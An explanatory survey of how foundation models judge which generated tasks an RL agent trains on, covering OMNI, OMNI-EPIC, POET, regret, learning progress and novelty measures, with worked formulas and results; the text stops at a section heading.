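# Foundation models as judges of which generated tasks an agent should train on

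## How a model comes to choose an agent's training tasks

Many AI agents learn by practising in simulated worlds. Engineers used to build those worlds and set the tasks by hand, and often still do. Around 2023, researchers began using foundation models for this work. These are large models pretrained on broad data, such as language models and vision-language models. A model acting as the generator writes a task for the agent to train on, often along with the code for the simulated world. A generator can keep producing tasks for as long as it has computing power, but much of the output is useless or broken. These systems therefore usually also have a judge, which is a model or a pipeline step that decides whether a generated task enters training.

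### One task, from description to training

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) explains how a language model turns a sentence into an environment, meaning the simulated world with its rules, starting state, reward function and end conditions. In its example, a small robot in a physics simulator has to cross a bridge with moving segments. The robot can drive forward and back, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The environment consists of a few Python functions. One places the robot at the start of the bridge, and another moves the robot and the bridge segments forward by one time step. The reward function returns a number at each step, which is higher when the robot has made progress, and a last function ends the attempt if the robot falls off. One attempt from start to finish is called a rollout.

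Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns the current situation into a choice of action, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. In the notation of Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, the value of a policy π in an environment M is

V^M(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

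where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, R is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula mentions a bridge. The words "cross the bridge" shape the agent only through R, and if R pays for something else, the agent learns something else.

For this reason some pipelines add a success check, which is code or a model that determines, separately from the reward, whether the agent accomplished the task. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to run forward. The success check tests whether the robot has passed a certain line. The reward function rewards forward speed and cyclic leg movements that resemble running, because a robot that got no reward before the line would rarely learn to reach it. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is harder to exploit because it takes no part in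 training. In pipelines for language-model agents, a single test script often both scores the attempt and supplies the reward.

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks or environments that adapts to the agent's progress. Liang and colleagues write it as a series of programs θ₁, …, θ_T and define an environment generator as a function from the current policy to the next environments. In Eurekaverse, their system for teaching parkour to a four-legged robot, a language model serves as the generator.

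### Why an endless supply needs a selector

Ordinary training has a target, but *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes open-ended learning as having no predefined final objective. Agents must cope with whatever the domain can produce. The hope is that the process will keep inventing new challenges and mastering them.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness formally. An observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artefact T after seeing everything up to time t is ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer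 history always makes an artefact easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system must be both. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer has nothing more to learn once it knows the distribution of the noise. Repeatedly switching to arbitrary new channels restores novelty but removes learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

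The definition has no separate term for interest. Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the observer's choice of error measure, so the interesting features are the ones the observer has decided to learn about. A person or a model still has to make that choice.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) shows why the choice of training tasks cannot be left to chance. A household agent could endlessly rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations, each of them learnable, but most tasks drawn at random are far too hard for the agent to make progress on. Bad picks also cost money, because training on one task in OMNI-EPIC takes about an hour on two workstation graphics processors.

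A selector should look for tasks that are both learnable and interesting. A task is learnable if the agent, with its present skills, would improve by training on it. It is interesting if it is new and worthwhile given what the agent has already learned. Learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate, is one measure of learnability. OMNI deliberately offers no formula for interestingness. It proposes instead that a foundation model has absorbed a human sense of what is interesting or boring from the human writing in its training data, and it calls a model prompted to apply that sense a model of interestingness, or MoI.

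Whether a task is learnable depends on the agent as well as the task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, compared three agents that search simulated houses for an object, and found that they failed under different conditions. Some agents struggle when the object is hard to see, others when the route crosses several rooms or is long before the object comes into view. A house that one agent has mastered can be too hard for another. To find learnable episodes, their system runs the agent five times in each candidate episode and keeps those in which it succeeds two or three times. A judge that reads only a task description, with no record of the agent, can at best guess how hard the task would be for agents in general.

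### Four defects

Suppose the robot now crosses a 30-metre bridge every time, and the generator writes four more tasks.

The first task is "enter the green zone", but the code happens to start the robot inside the zone. This task is trivial because the robot succeeds at once and has nothing to learn. In the second, the robot must pull a lever to open a door, but the lever is behind the door. This task is unsolvable, though in a table of results it looks the same as one that is only too hard for now. The third task, a bridge of 31 metres, is redundant. In the last, the robot must push a box into a corner, and the reward function gives one point for every step in which the robot touches the box. The robot can earn the full reward by leaning on the box until time runs out. This is a degenerate reward, which an agent can earn without doing the task described.

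Trivial and redundant tasks mostly waste computing, but a degenerate reward does more harm because it trains the agent in a wrong behaviour. These defects can also be hard to recognise. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a language model writes in a single pass often have convoluted wording but can be solved by models of similar ability, so their difficulty is "largely cosmetic". An agent's results can also mislead. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) notes that a task may appear hard because the environment makes it impossible to solve, or easy because the agent has seen it before or has found a shortcut.

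### Where a judgement can fall

A pipeline can put its judge at any of five points, and most use more than one. The problems a judge can detect depend on what is available at that point, which may be the task's name, a description, code, or a record of attempts.

| Point of judgement | Trivial | Unsolvable | Redundant | Degenerate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a fixed list | If the agent's success rates are at hand | Suspected, if success stays at zero | Yes | No |
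| Proposing a task | A guess | Crude cases only | Yes, against the earlier tasks in the prompt | No, there is no code yet |
| Filtering after the code is written | Some cases | Some cases | Yes | Often, by reading the code |
| Checking success | Yes, success comes at once | Suspected, no attempt succeeds | No | Yes, if the check is sound and separate |
| Revising after training | Yes | Suspected | Only by comparison with the archive | Only if success is measured apart from reward |

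The simplest arrangement is to choose tasks from a fixed list. In OMNI's experiments with Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, how often each task is chosen depends on the agent's learning progress, and tasks the language model judges boring are chosen a thousandth as often. The model's judgments are used to filter out redundant tasks, while the learning-progress measurements account for difficulty. The rewards aren't checked for faults during training because people wrote and tested them beforehand.

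When the generator proposes the tasks itself, part of the judging happens inside its prompt. OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks already tried and whether the agent learned them, and shows the generator five learned and five failed tasks when asking for a new one that is learnable and interesting. Eurekaverse generates its first batch without such a record, and Liang and colleagues note that the language model at that stage has "zero knowledge" of what the robot can do. Redundancy is the most obvious defect in generated tasks, and fixed rules can catch some of it. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for agents that operate desktop and web applications, sends a task back for rewriting if its text scores too close in meaning to an earlier task's, or if it shares more than half of its four-token sequences with an earlier task. These rules catch near-copies but would miss a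 redundant task in different wording.

Once a task's code is written, the first filter is whether it runs, but passing this filter does not guarantee that the task can be solved. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a pipeline that generates machine-learning research tasks, 555 of 914 candidates passed verification. GPT-5 then had up to 256 attempts at each of these and never produced a valid solution for 72 of them. Those 72 may be broken or just too hard for GPT-5.

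Mechanical checks of the code's structure also miss many faults. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 working websites with tasks for web agents, and found an executable way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Rule-based checks of links and database fields raised the share to 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 reviewer raised it to 70.4%. Their own method, which combines several verifiers with repairs, raised it to 94.8%. They stress that an agent trained in the raw websites gets blamed for failures that the websites caused.

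Reading the code can expose bad rewards too. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 compare the instruction, scoring test and environment files of generated command-line tasks without running the tasks. In TMax, the cleanest of three public collections, the model flagged 40.4% of tasks because their tests were so weak that a made-up answer in the right format would pass. To check solvability, they had GPT-5.4 attempt the remaining tasks and dropped those it failed twice. Much also depends on what the prompt asks. OMNI-EPIC's filter receives the full code of a new task along with ten similar old ones, but the prompt asks whether the new task is interesting. Any one of several qualities, including being fun to watch, is enough for a yes. The criteria don't include solvability or whether the reward matches the description.

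CUA-Gym filters its tasks partly by having a model attempt them. A vote among several language models first removed roughly 3,100 candidates, mostly for faults in the setup, the reward or the instruction. A strong model then attempts each remaining task several times. Reward code scores the outcome, and a vision-language model scores it again from the final screenshot. The pipeline discards a task as plausibly unsolvable if both scores are always zero, and as plausibly trivial if both are perfect on the first attempt. If the two scores disagree, the pipeline sends the reward function back for correction. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks. However, the strong model is not the agent in training, so a task that is trivial for it might have suited a weaker agent.

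Finally, a model can revise tasks after the agent has trained on them. OMNI-EPIC returns a failed task to the generator, which may change the reward or simplify the world. Eurekaverse gives the language model the best policy's success rate and reward terms and asks for a variation on each environment. These numbers measure how well the agent performed but don't show why. If the success rate rises after a revision, the generator may have fixed a fault in the task or made the task too easy.

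### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these judges bears on several different questions, and a good result on one does not imply good results on the others. Theory can show that a given formula for learnability or interest must fail under stated conditions, as with the noisy television, but not how often those conditions arise in practice or what a particular model will do.

Experiments with planted bad tasks are the cleanest test of a model's judgement because the right answers are known. OMNI, for example, mixed in repeats such as collecting two, three or more pieces of wood. The result covers only the kinds of fault that were planted, though, and a generator's accidental faults may well be subtler. An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, uses the generator's real output and compares pipelines with and without the judge. It is convincing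 to the extent that it measures what the agents did, and partly circular if the outcome measure includes another foundation model's opinion of the tasks. Experiments that use the agent's own results to steer generation show what those measurements add, but any gain may have nothing to do with the model's judgement.

Other studies test the judgement directly. A researcher can ask a model to predict a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it, then compare the prediction with how agents perform. Krsteski and Meyer caution that difficulty estimated from successes and failures also reflects infeasible tasks, strict scoring and familiarity, so a model could judge the intended task correctly and still score badly. Judgements of how interesting a task is can only be compared with people's. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), vision-language models replace the human users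 of Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by picking the ones they liked. Such comparisons can show whether a model's taste resembles ours, but not whether agents learn more from tasks that people find interesting.

Audits of accepted tasks and reports from large pipelines provide many real faults to study, which small experiments do not. But the auditor is often a language model itself, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs raises false alarms and misses faults. A count of rejected tasks does not show that the rejections were right. Testing that would require training a second agent on the unfiltered pool. Even when the trained agent improves, the judge's selection may not be the cause. Yao and colleagues report larger gains from fewer than 30% of the TMax tasks, but their recipe changes the reward as well as the selection.

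## Formulas for learnability and interest, and where they fail

Researchers used formulas to choose training tasks automatically before language models could help. Most of these formulas need only the agent's own scores. OMNI still uses one of them alongside its language model. The argument for adding the model is that the formulas accept some kinds of task they should reject.

### Bands of difficulty

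The simplest rule is to keep a task if the agent does neither too badly nor too well on it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied this rule to a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. POET makes new courses by randomly altering old ones, for instance with a wider gap or a higher stump. It tries an agent on each new course and keeps the course only if

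50 ≤ score ≤ 300

The walker loses 100 points for falling, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET alters a course only if that course's own agent has scored at least 200, and it gives priority to the new courses that differ most from earlier ones.

The resulting courses were very hard to learn directly. When Wang and colleagues trained fresh agents on three of them, with five runs each, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. POET's own agents passed 230 on all three. This is good evidence for working up to hard tasks, but POET also copies agents from one course to another, so the result can't be attributed to the band alone.

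The limits of the band were picked by hand for one walker and one scoring rule. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, point out a deeper fault. They trained an agent to fetch items in Minecraft, where jungle planks are available only if the agent starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of attempts, an agent that has mastered the task still succeeds only 20% of the time, so a band from 10% to 90% would keep the task forever.

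### Regret

Regret replaces the hand-set limits with a comparison. It measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in the same environment:

Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π)

Here θ stands for the environment's settings, U_θ for the expected total reward, π for the agent's policy and π* for the best policy in that environment. Regret is zero for both mastered and impossible tasks, because no policy could do better than the agent's in either case.

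The best policy is usually unknown, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a second agent to stand in for it. In their system, PAIRED, an adversary network builds mazes for both the protagonist, which is the agent they want to train, and the second agent, called the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it gains nothing from a maze with no way out. Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

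In practice, PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. Taking the best of several attempts inflates the estimate when returns depend on luck. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the agent does. Its true regret is zero, because the best policy also averages 0.5. But with five attempts the antagonist gets a 1 at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, so the estimated regret is about 0.47. A predictable task on which the protagonist scores 0.7 out of a possible 1 has a regret of only 0.3, so the adversary will choose the coin-toss task instead. Kanitscheider and colleagues raise this objection to regret-based selection in general.

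Even exact regret can mislead when the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. For example, two rooms may look alike but have exits on opposite sides, and the agent may have time for only one guess. No single policy is perfect in both rooms, even though each room has a perfect policy of its own. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the shortfall that training cannot remove "irreducible regret".

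Later methods often drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's value function V, its prediction of the reward still to come. One such estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo, is

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

where R_max is the highest return the agent has had on that level, oₜ is what it observes at step t, and T is the length of the attempt. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results beat the prediction and ignores disappointments.

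In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested MaxMC and positive value loss on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with whether the agent could solve a level sometimes but not always. Positive value loss correlated weakly, with so much scatter that mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones. They suspect that the value estimate V was inaccurate because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. They also tried an ideal version of regret that scored levels by the agent's failure rate and drew only on solvable levels. It did as well as the best method in the study, but without the restriction it did badly because it picked unsolvable levels. Regret therefore works when the solvable levels are already known, but a judge of generated tasks has to identify them as part of its job.

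A newer estimate has the same problem. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, score a level highly when the agent does worse than its value function predicted, which tends to happen on hard levels. The value function can overestimate how well the agent will do on an impossible level, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This removes the impossible levels, but also every solvable level that is still too hard for the agent.

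### The variance of success

Rutherford and colleagues abandoned regret for a simpler score, which Tzannetos and colleagues had proposed in 2023. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, the score is

p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task, is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. One can read p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a yes-or-no result. Tzannetos and colleagues showed mathematically that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

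By default, the method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half the training levels from them for the next 50 rounds. It outperformed the regret-based methods in four test domains, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used the score to choose levels.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict the formula to deterministic tasks with yes-or-no outcomes because chance can keep the score above zero when the agent has nothing left to learn. The coin toss gets the top score forever, and jungle planks settle at 0.16. The house-search system described earlier has the same weakness. It keeps episodes that the agent solves two or three times out of five, and a coin toss would pass that filter five times in eight.

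### Learning progress, step by step

An agent can have the same success rate at guessing a coin toss as it has on a half-learned task, but its success rate on the half-learned task used to be lower. Learning progress measures that change.

Measuring it is harder than it sounds. Two readings taken close together differ mostly by chance, while readings far apart blur recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the expected squared error is approximately

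2σ̄²/(nΔt²) + ¼ μ″² Δt²

where Δt is the time between readings, n the number of attempts per reading, σ̄² the variance of a single result and μ″ the curvature of the true success curve. A longer gap shrinks the noise term and inflates the curvature term, so the best gap is somewhere in between. Instead of comparing two moments, they keep a fast and a slow moving average for each task.

Zhang and colleagues use this scheme in OMNI with one extra step at the start. They measure the agent's success rate t_eval and rescale it against t_rdn, the rate that random actions achieve:

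t_norm = (t_eval − t_rdn) / (1 − t_rdn)

A result no better than chance becomes 0 and a perfect one becomes 1. The fast average then moves a tenth of the way towards the new value, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one:

p_recent ← 0.1 t_norm + 0.9 p_recent

p_gradual ← 0.1 p_recent + 0.9 p_gradual

When the agent improves, p_recent pulls ahead. When improvement stops, p_gradual catches up. Both averages go through a reweighting function before the comparison:

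f(p) = (1 − p_θ)p / (p + p_θ(1 − 2p)), with p_θ = 0.1

LP = | f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual) |

The function stretches differences between low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes 0.19, but one from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes only 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many tasks at least occasionally, so they valued the first few successes on a new task more than perfecting an old one. This stretching also offsets the delay in the averages, because success rates are lowest when learning begins.

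The table works through four invented tasks whose averages had settled before the last three evaluations.

| Task | Random policy | Last three success rates | p_recent | p_gradual | LP | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0% | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Improving | 20% | 28%, 36%, 44% | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
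| Coin toss | 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the improving task, normalisation turns the three success rates into 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The fast average rises from 0 to 0.010, 0.029 and 0.056, while the slow one reaches only 0.009. Reweighting turns the final pair into 0.35 and 0.08, a difference of 0.27. Without normalisation, both averages would have started at 0.2, where the reweighting function is flatter, and the same improvement would have scored 0.04. Zhang and colleagues added normalisation to remove this bias against tasks that random actions sometimes solve. In Crafter, their agents learned more tasks with it than without it.

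The last stage turns the scores into sampling probabilities. It converts each score to standard deviations from the average, then passes the result through an S-shaped curve so that one or two tasks cannot take up all the training time. In the Minecraft version, roughly the top fifth of tasks get about 90% of the sampling weight.

The formula uses an absolute value because agents forget. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, their agent repeatedly practised on the surface, lost its skill at finding underground items and learned it again. Counting losses as well prevented these cycles, but the reweighting makes the measure slow to react. If the success rate on a mastered task falls from 95% to 50%, the task's score after three evaluations is only 0.014, about a twentieth of the improving task's score.

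With the full measure, the Minecraft agent learned to fetch 82 of 107 items at least 5% of the time. An agent with the same exploration bonus but uniformly chosen tasks learned to fetch about 70. Kanitscheider and colleagues report one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They found little variation between runs, however.

### What learning progress misses

Learning progress filters out the coin toss in the table, but real measurements are noisy. The reweighting function is steepest near zero, so when each evaluation has few attempts, some of that noise will look like progress.

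A more basic problem is that the measure depends on past successes. A task scores zero until the agent begins to succeed at it, so a task just within reach gets the same score as an impossible one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of peeling an egg. An agent that already handles delicate objects may need only more attempts, but it scores zero because it has not yet succeeded. People also include impossible tasks in their lists by accident. The Minecraft list originally had six more items, which Kanitscheider and colleagues later realised the agent could never obtain. They also warn that estimating progress on every task takes a lot of computation as the number of tasks grows, and a generator keeps adding more.

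A degenerate reward can even raise a task's score. If the code counts leaning on a box as success, the success rate rises as the robot learns to lean, so the task scores high on learning progress.

These formulas can also favour endless small variants of a task, because each uses only the agent's results on a single task and ignores how that task relates to others. If a skill carries over completely, as from a 30-metre bridge to a 31-metre one, the agent succeeds from the start and the variant is filtered out. Variants that each need a little practice are not. In the silverware example, every new arrangement can start at a middling success rate and improve, so it scores well on regret, p(1 − p) and learning progress. By the time the agent has mastered it, the generator has written another, so the agent could show high learning progress forever while training only on silverware arrangements.

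### Novelty

An obvious repair is to score a task by how much it differs from earlier ones. Novelty search, a method that influenced POET, keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects new ones purely for being different. A common version uses the average distance to the k nearest entries in the archive:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, xᵢ)

Novelty then depends on how distance is measured. A 31-metre bridge is close to a 30-metre one in length, but the same bridge in a new colour may seem far from the original if distance is measured in pixels. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can exploit a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes a similar weakness in counting how often something has come up before. If there are more possible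 objects than the agent will ever meet, the count depends entirely on which objects the designer treats as the same.

### Interest as progress in compression

Other measures define interest by what the learner gains. Prediction error is the crudest of them and fails on the noisy television. Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the learner's beliefs, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before. Compression progress counts the bits needed to write down both the learner's model and the data that the model leaves unexplained:

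progress = [L(model) + L(data | model)]_before − [L(model) + L(data | model)]_after

Random noise yields no progress, because no model can compress it. A familiar pattern yields none either, so a learner that already understood how to arrange silverware in general would gain little from another arrangement. But the learner has to train on something before anyone can compute the score.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They treat the learner's present knowledge and a new object as one string of bits, and track the length of its best description as they allow more complex models. Now and then the length drops suddenly, which marks the discovery of some structure. Suppose the last drop came at model complexity m̂ and the search has now reached complexity t. The probability of any further drop is

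P(further drop) = 2^(−(t − m̂) + O(log n))

where n is the length of the string. Apart from the logarithmic term, each additional bit of complexity without a discovery halves the chance of another.

The answer depends on which strings the learner is likely to encounter. The formula holds if shorter strings are more likely, and holds approximately if strings that short programs can produce are more likely. The second assumption raises the expected progress by a factor that grows with the square of the complexity that can still be compressed. But if strings that take a long time to compute are also unlikely, the expected progress falls to about zero.

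These theorems describe the best compression that any program could achieve, on a time scale that grows faster than any computable function. Applying them to real systems requires assuming that a well-tuned learner stays close to this ideal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same trends in experiments on three simple models of computation, none of which is an agent practising tasks. They suggest returning to whatever produced a discovery most recently. They contrast this with methods that rely on the size of the latest improvement, such as learning-progress curricula, although the gap between the two moving averages also closes once improvement stops. Neither rule helps with a task that the agent has not tried.

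### Information that pays

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, question the account of open-endedness as novelty plus learnability, which Hughes and colleagues had proposed. An agent could go on producing behaviour that is both new and learnable without getting better at anything. Their alternative ties information to reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose an action with expected reward of at least ρ:

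B_ρ = inf { I(θ; A) : E[r_θ(A)] ≥ ρ }

Here θ is the unknown part of the environment, A the action, r_θ(A) its average reward, and I the mutual information between θ and A. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time.

Zhu and Van Roy analyze bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward but never changes the environment, and find that the standard ones are not open-ended. With a finite set of actions 𝒜, specifying one takes at most log |𝒜| units of information, so the agent eventually needs no more information. With infinitely many actions whose values are drawn independently from one distribution, the need for information grows at most logarithmically, so these bandits aren't open-ended either.

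Their open-ended example is an endless list of items with hidden values that average −1. The agent picks any finite set of items and receives the sum of their values plus noise. Only about one item in six has a positive value, but there are always more to find. An agent that considers only a fixed number of items eventually stops improving, and a standard method that considers the whole list at once picks far too many items with negative values. An agent that gradually extends the list it considers can keep improving.

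By this definition, endlessly rearranging silverware is not open-ended unless new arrangements bring more reward. But the definition takes the reward as given, and in a generated task the reward is also in doubt. The definition also does not score individual candidate tasks, and the successful agent needs a schedule its designers supply in advance.

### The case for a model of interestingness

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the failures of hand-made measures that researchers should stop looking for a formula. They quote the American judge Potter Stewart, "I know it when I see it." People can see that yet another arrangement of forks is dull, even if they can't define dullness. OMNI depends on its language model having learned this sense from human writing. The prompt lists what the agent already does well, so the model can compare tasks with each other, which the learnability formulas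 can't do. OMNI's agents learned more than agents guided by learning progress alone.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach has worked in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. What helps a person learn may not help a network that knows different things and learns differently. A language model also cannot inspect its own workings to predict what it is about to learn, and it has even less access to another agent's. The objection matters least in kitchens and simple games, where anybody would recognise the planted dull tasks. It is more serious in areas people have not explored, where they may have written little about which directions are promising.

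Zhang and colleagues raise another problem, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They apply it first to hand-made measures of novelty and then to their own model. If someone fine-tuned a generator to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, the generator might learn to produce uninteresting tasks that the model still rates highly. The risk is smaller in OMNI's Crafter experiments, where the model labels a fixed list of tasks, which cannot adapt to its mistakes. It grows when a pipeline writes many candidates and keeps the ones its judge accepts, because this selects for tasks that the judge wrongly accepts. Training the generator on the judge's verdicts would select for them much more strongly.

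Zhang and colleagues propose open-endedness with human feedback as a remedy. People evaluate the judgements of a pretrained model of interestingness, and the model is fine-tuned on their answers as often as necessary. The method follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements teach a system a quality that is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as a good backflip. Zhang and colleagues expect the extra training to correct poor judgements and adapt the model to a particular domain, but they leave the experiment to future work. People would have to supply new ratings whenever the generator's tasks exploited a new flaw in the judge, and they could rate only a small part of an endless supply of tasks. Their ratings would also record what people find interesting, so it would remain uncertain whether agents learn most from such tasks.

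## Experiments with known bad tasks mixed in

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI by mixing a few useful tasks with many useless ones and counting how many tasks an agent learned. Because they chose the useless tasks themselves, they could also build a judge that was right by definition and see how close the language model came to it. Pipelines that train on freshly generated tasks can't make this comparison because no one has labeled those tasks as useful or useless.

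### The planted tasks

The main experiment used Crafter. Zhang and colleagues removed the game's survival elements and kept 15 of its 22 tasks, such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe. They counted these 15 as interesting.

The experiment also included 90 boring tasks, which ask for the same things in larger numbers, such as four pieces of wood or three stone swords. Another 1,023 tasks represented goals far beyond the agent's abilities, and their success rates were recorded as zero throughout. The learning-progress measure therefore filtered them out regardless of how the language model rated them. As a result, the experiment can show whether a model recognises repetition, but not whether it would recognise an impossible task.

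The second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions in four small rooms. There are four kinds of instruction: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. A task strings together up to five of them, which makes

4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364

tasks. Nobody needed to plant boring tasks here, because most of the long sequences only recombine the same few skills.

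### How the judge sorts the tasks

Each time OMNI updates its learning-progress scores, it also sorts the tasks in rounds:

1. OMNI takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
2. It sends the language model the names of the tasks labelled interesting so far, described as tasks the agent does well, together with the names of the unlabelled tasks.
3. The model answers True (interesting) or False (boring) for each unlabelled task. OMNI labels the False ones boring and starts the next round.

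Suppose the agent is best at collecting one piece of wood. That task becomes the first interesting one, and the model should then reject the tasks of collecting two to ten pieces. The next task labelled interesting might be placing a table, whereas without the model's answer the next task might have been collecting two pieces of wood.

The model judges tasks only by their names. The success rates affect only the order in which tasks come up, and the prompt describes every task labelled interesting as one the agent does well, even if the agent has only just started learning it.

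The Crafter experiment used GPT-3, with three worked examples in the prompt. In the first, the player is good at collecting wood, and the example marks one, two and three pieces of wood as False but drinks, swords, pickaxes and furnaces as True, in any number. The other two examples do the same with iron pickaxes and with placing stone. All 90 planted tasks are repeats of this kind, so GPT-3 could get them right by continuing the pattern. The experiment is therefore a weaker test than it first appears of whether GPT-3 absorbed a sense of what is interesting from human writing. The BabyAI prompt, written for GPT-4, likewise gives three examples that reject recombinations of skills the agent already has.

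### What a good judge is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much it can matter in Crafter that OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. An agent that picks uniformly from all 1,128 tasks gets an interesting one 15/1,128 = 1.3% of the time. Learning progress removes the impossible tasks. If the other 105 all show equal progress, the share of interesting tasks rises to 15/105 = 14%. A perfect judge raises it to

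15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 99.4%

The gain is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly passed nine of the 90 boring tasks, the share of picks that go to interesting tasks would fall to 62%. If it wrongly rejected one of the interesting tasks, the agent would practise that task about once in 14,000 picks. Later rounds of sorting could correct the error, but only if the judge's answer changed.

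### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with uniform sampling, with learning progress alone, and with OMNI, using ten runs of 100 million steps for each method in each game. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Crafter figures exclude the impossible tasks.

| Measure | Uniform | Learning progress | OMNI |
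|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned, of 105 | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| Crafter: average success, all 105 | 3.0% (2.6–3.3) | 42% (41–43) | 56% (54–58) |
| Crafter: average success, interesting tasks | 10.3% (8.7–12.0) | 52% (50–56) | 78% (76–80) |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |
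| BabyAI: average success, all tasks | 0.47% (0.46–0.50) | 0.59% (0.55–0.62) | 0.75% (0.73–0.77) |

Learning progress accounts for most of the improvement in Crafter, but the judge's contribution is also large, well beyond what random variation would explain. In BabyAI, the judge doubled the number of tasks learned, although the agent still failed at nearly all tasks.

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, despite hardly ever practising them directly. This is probably because advanced items in Crafter need several pieces of wood or stone, so an agent that practises making a pickaxe also practises collecting materials repeatedly. In a game without such dependencies, skipping the boring tasks might leave the agent worse at them.

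The intervals reflect how much training varied across the ten runs but not how much the judge's answers would vary, because Zhang and colleagues saved GPT-3's answers and reused them across runs.

### The oracle and a simpler filter

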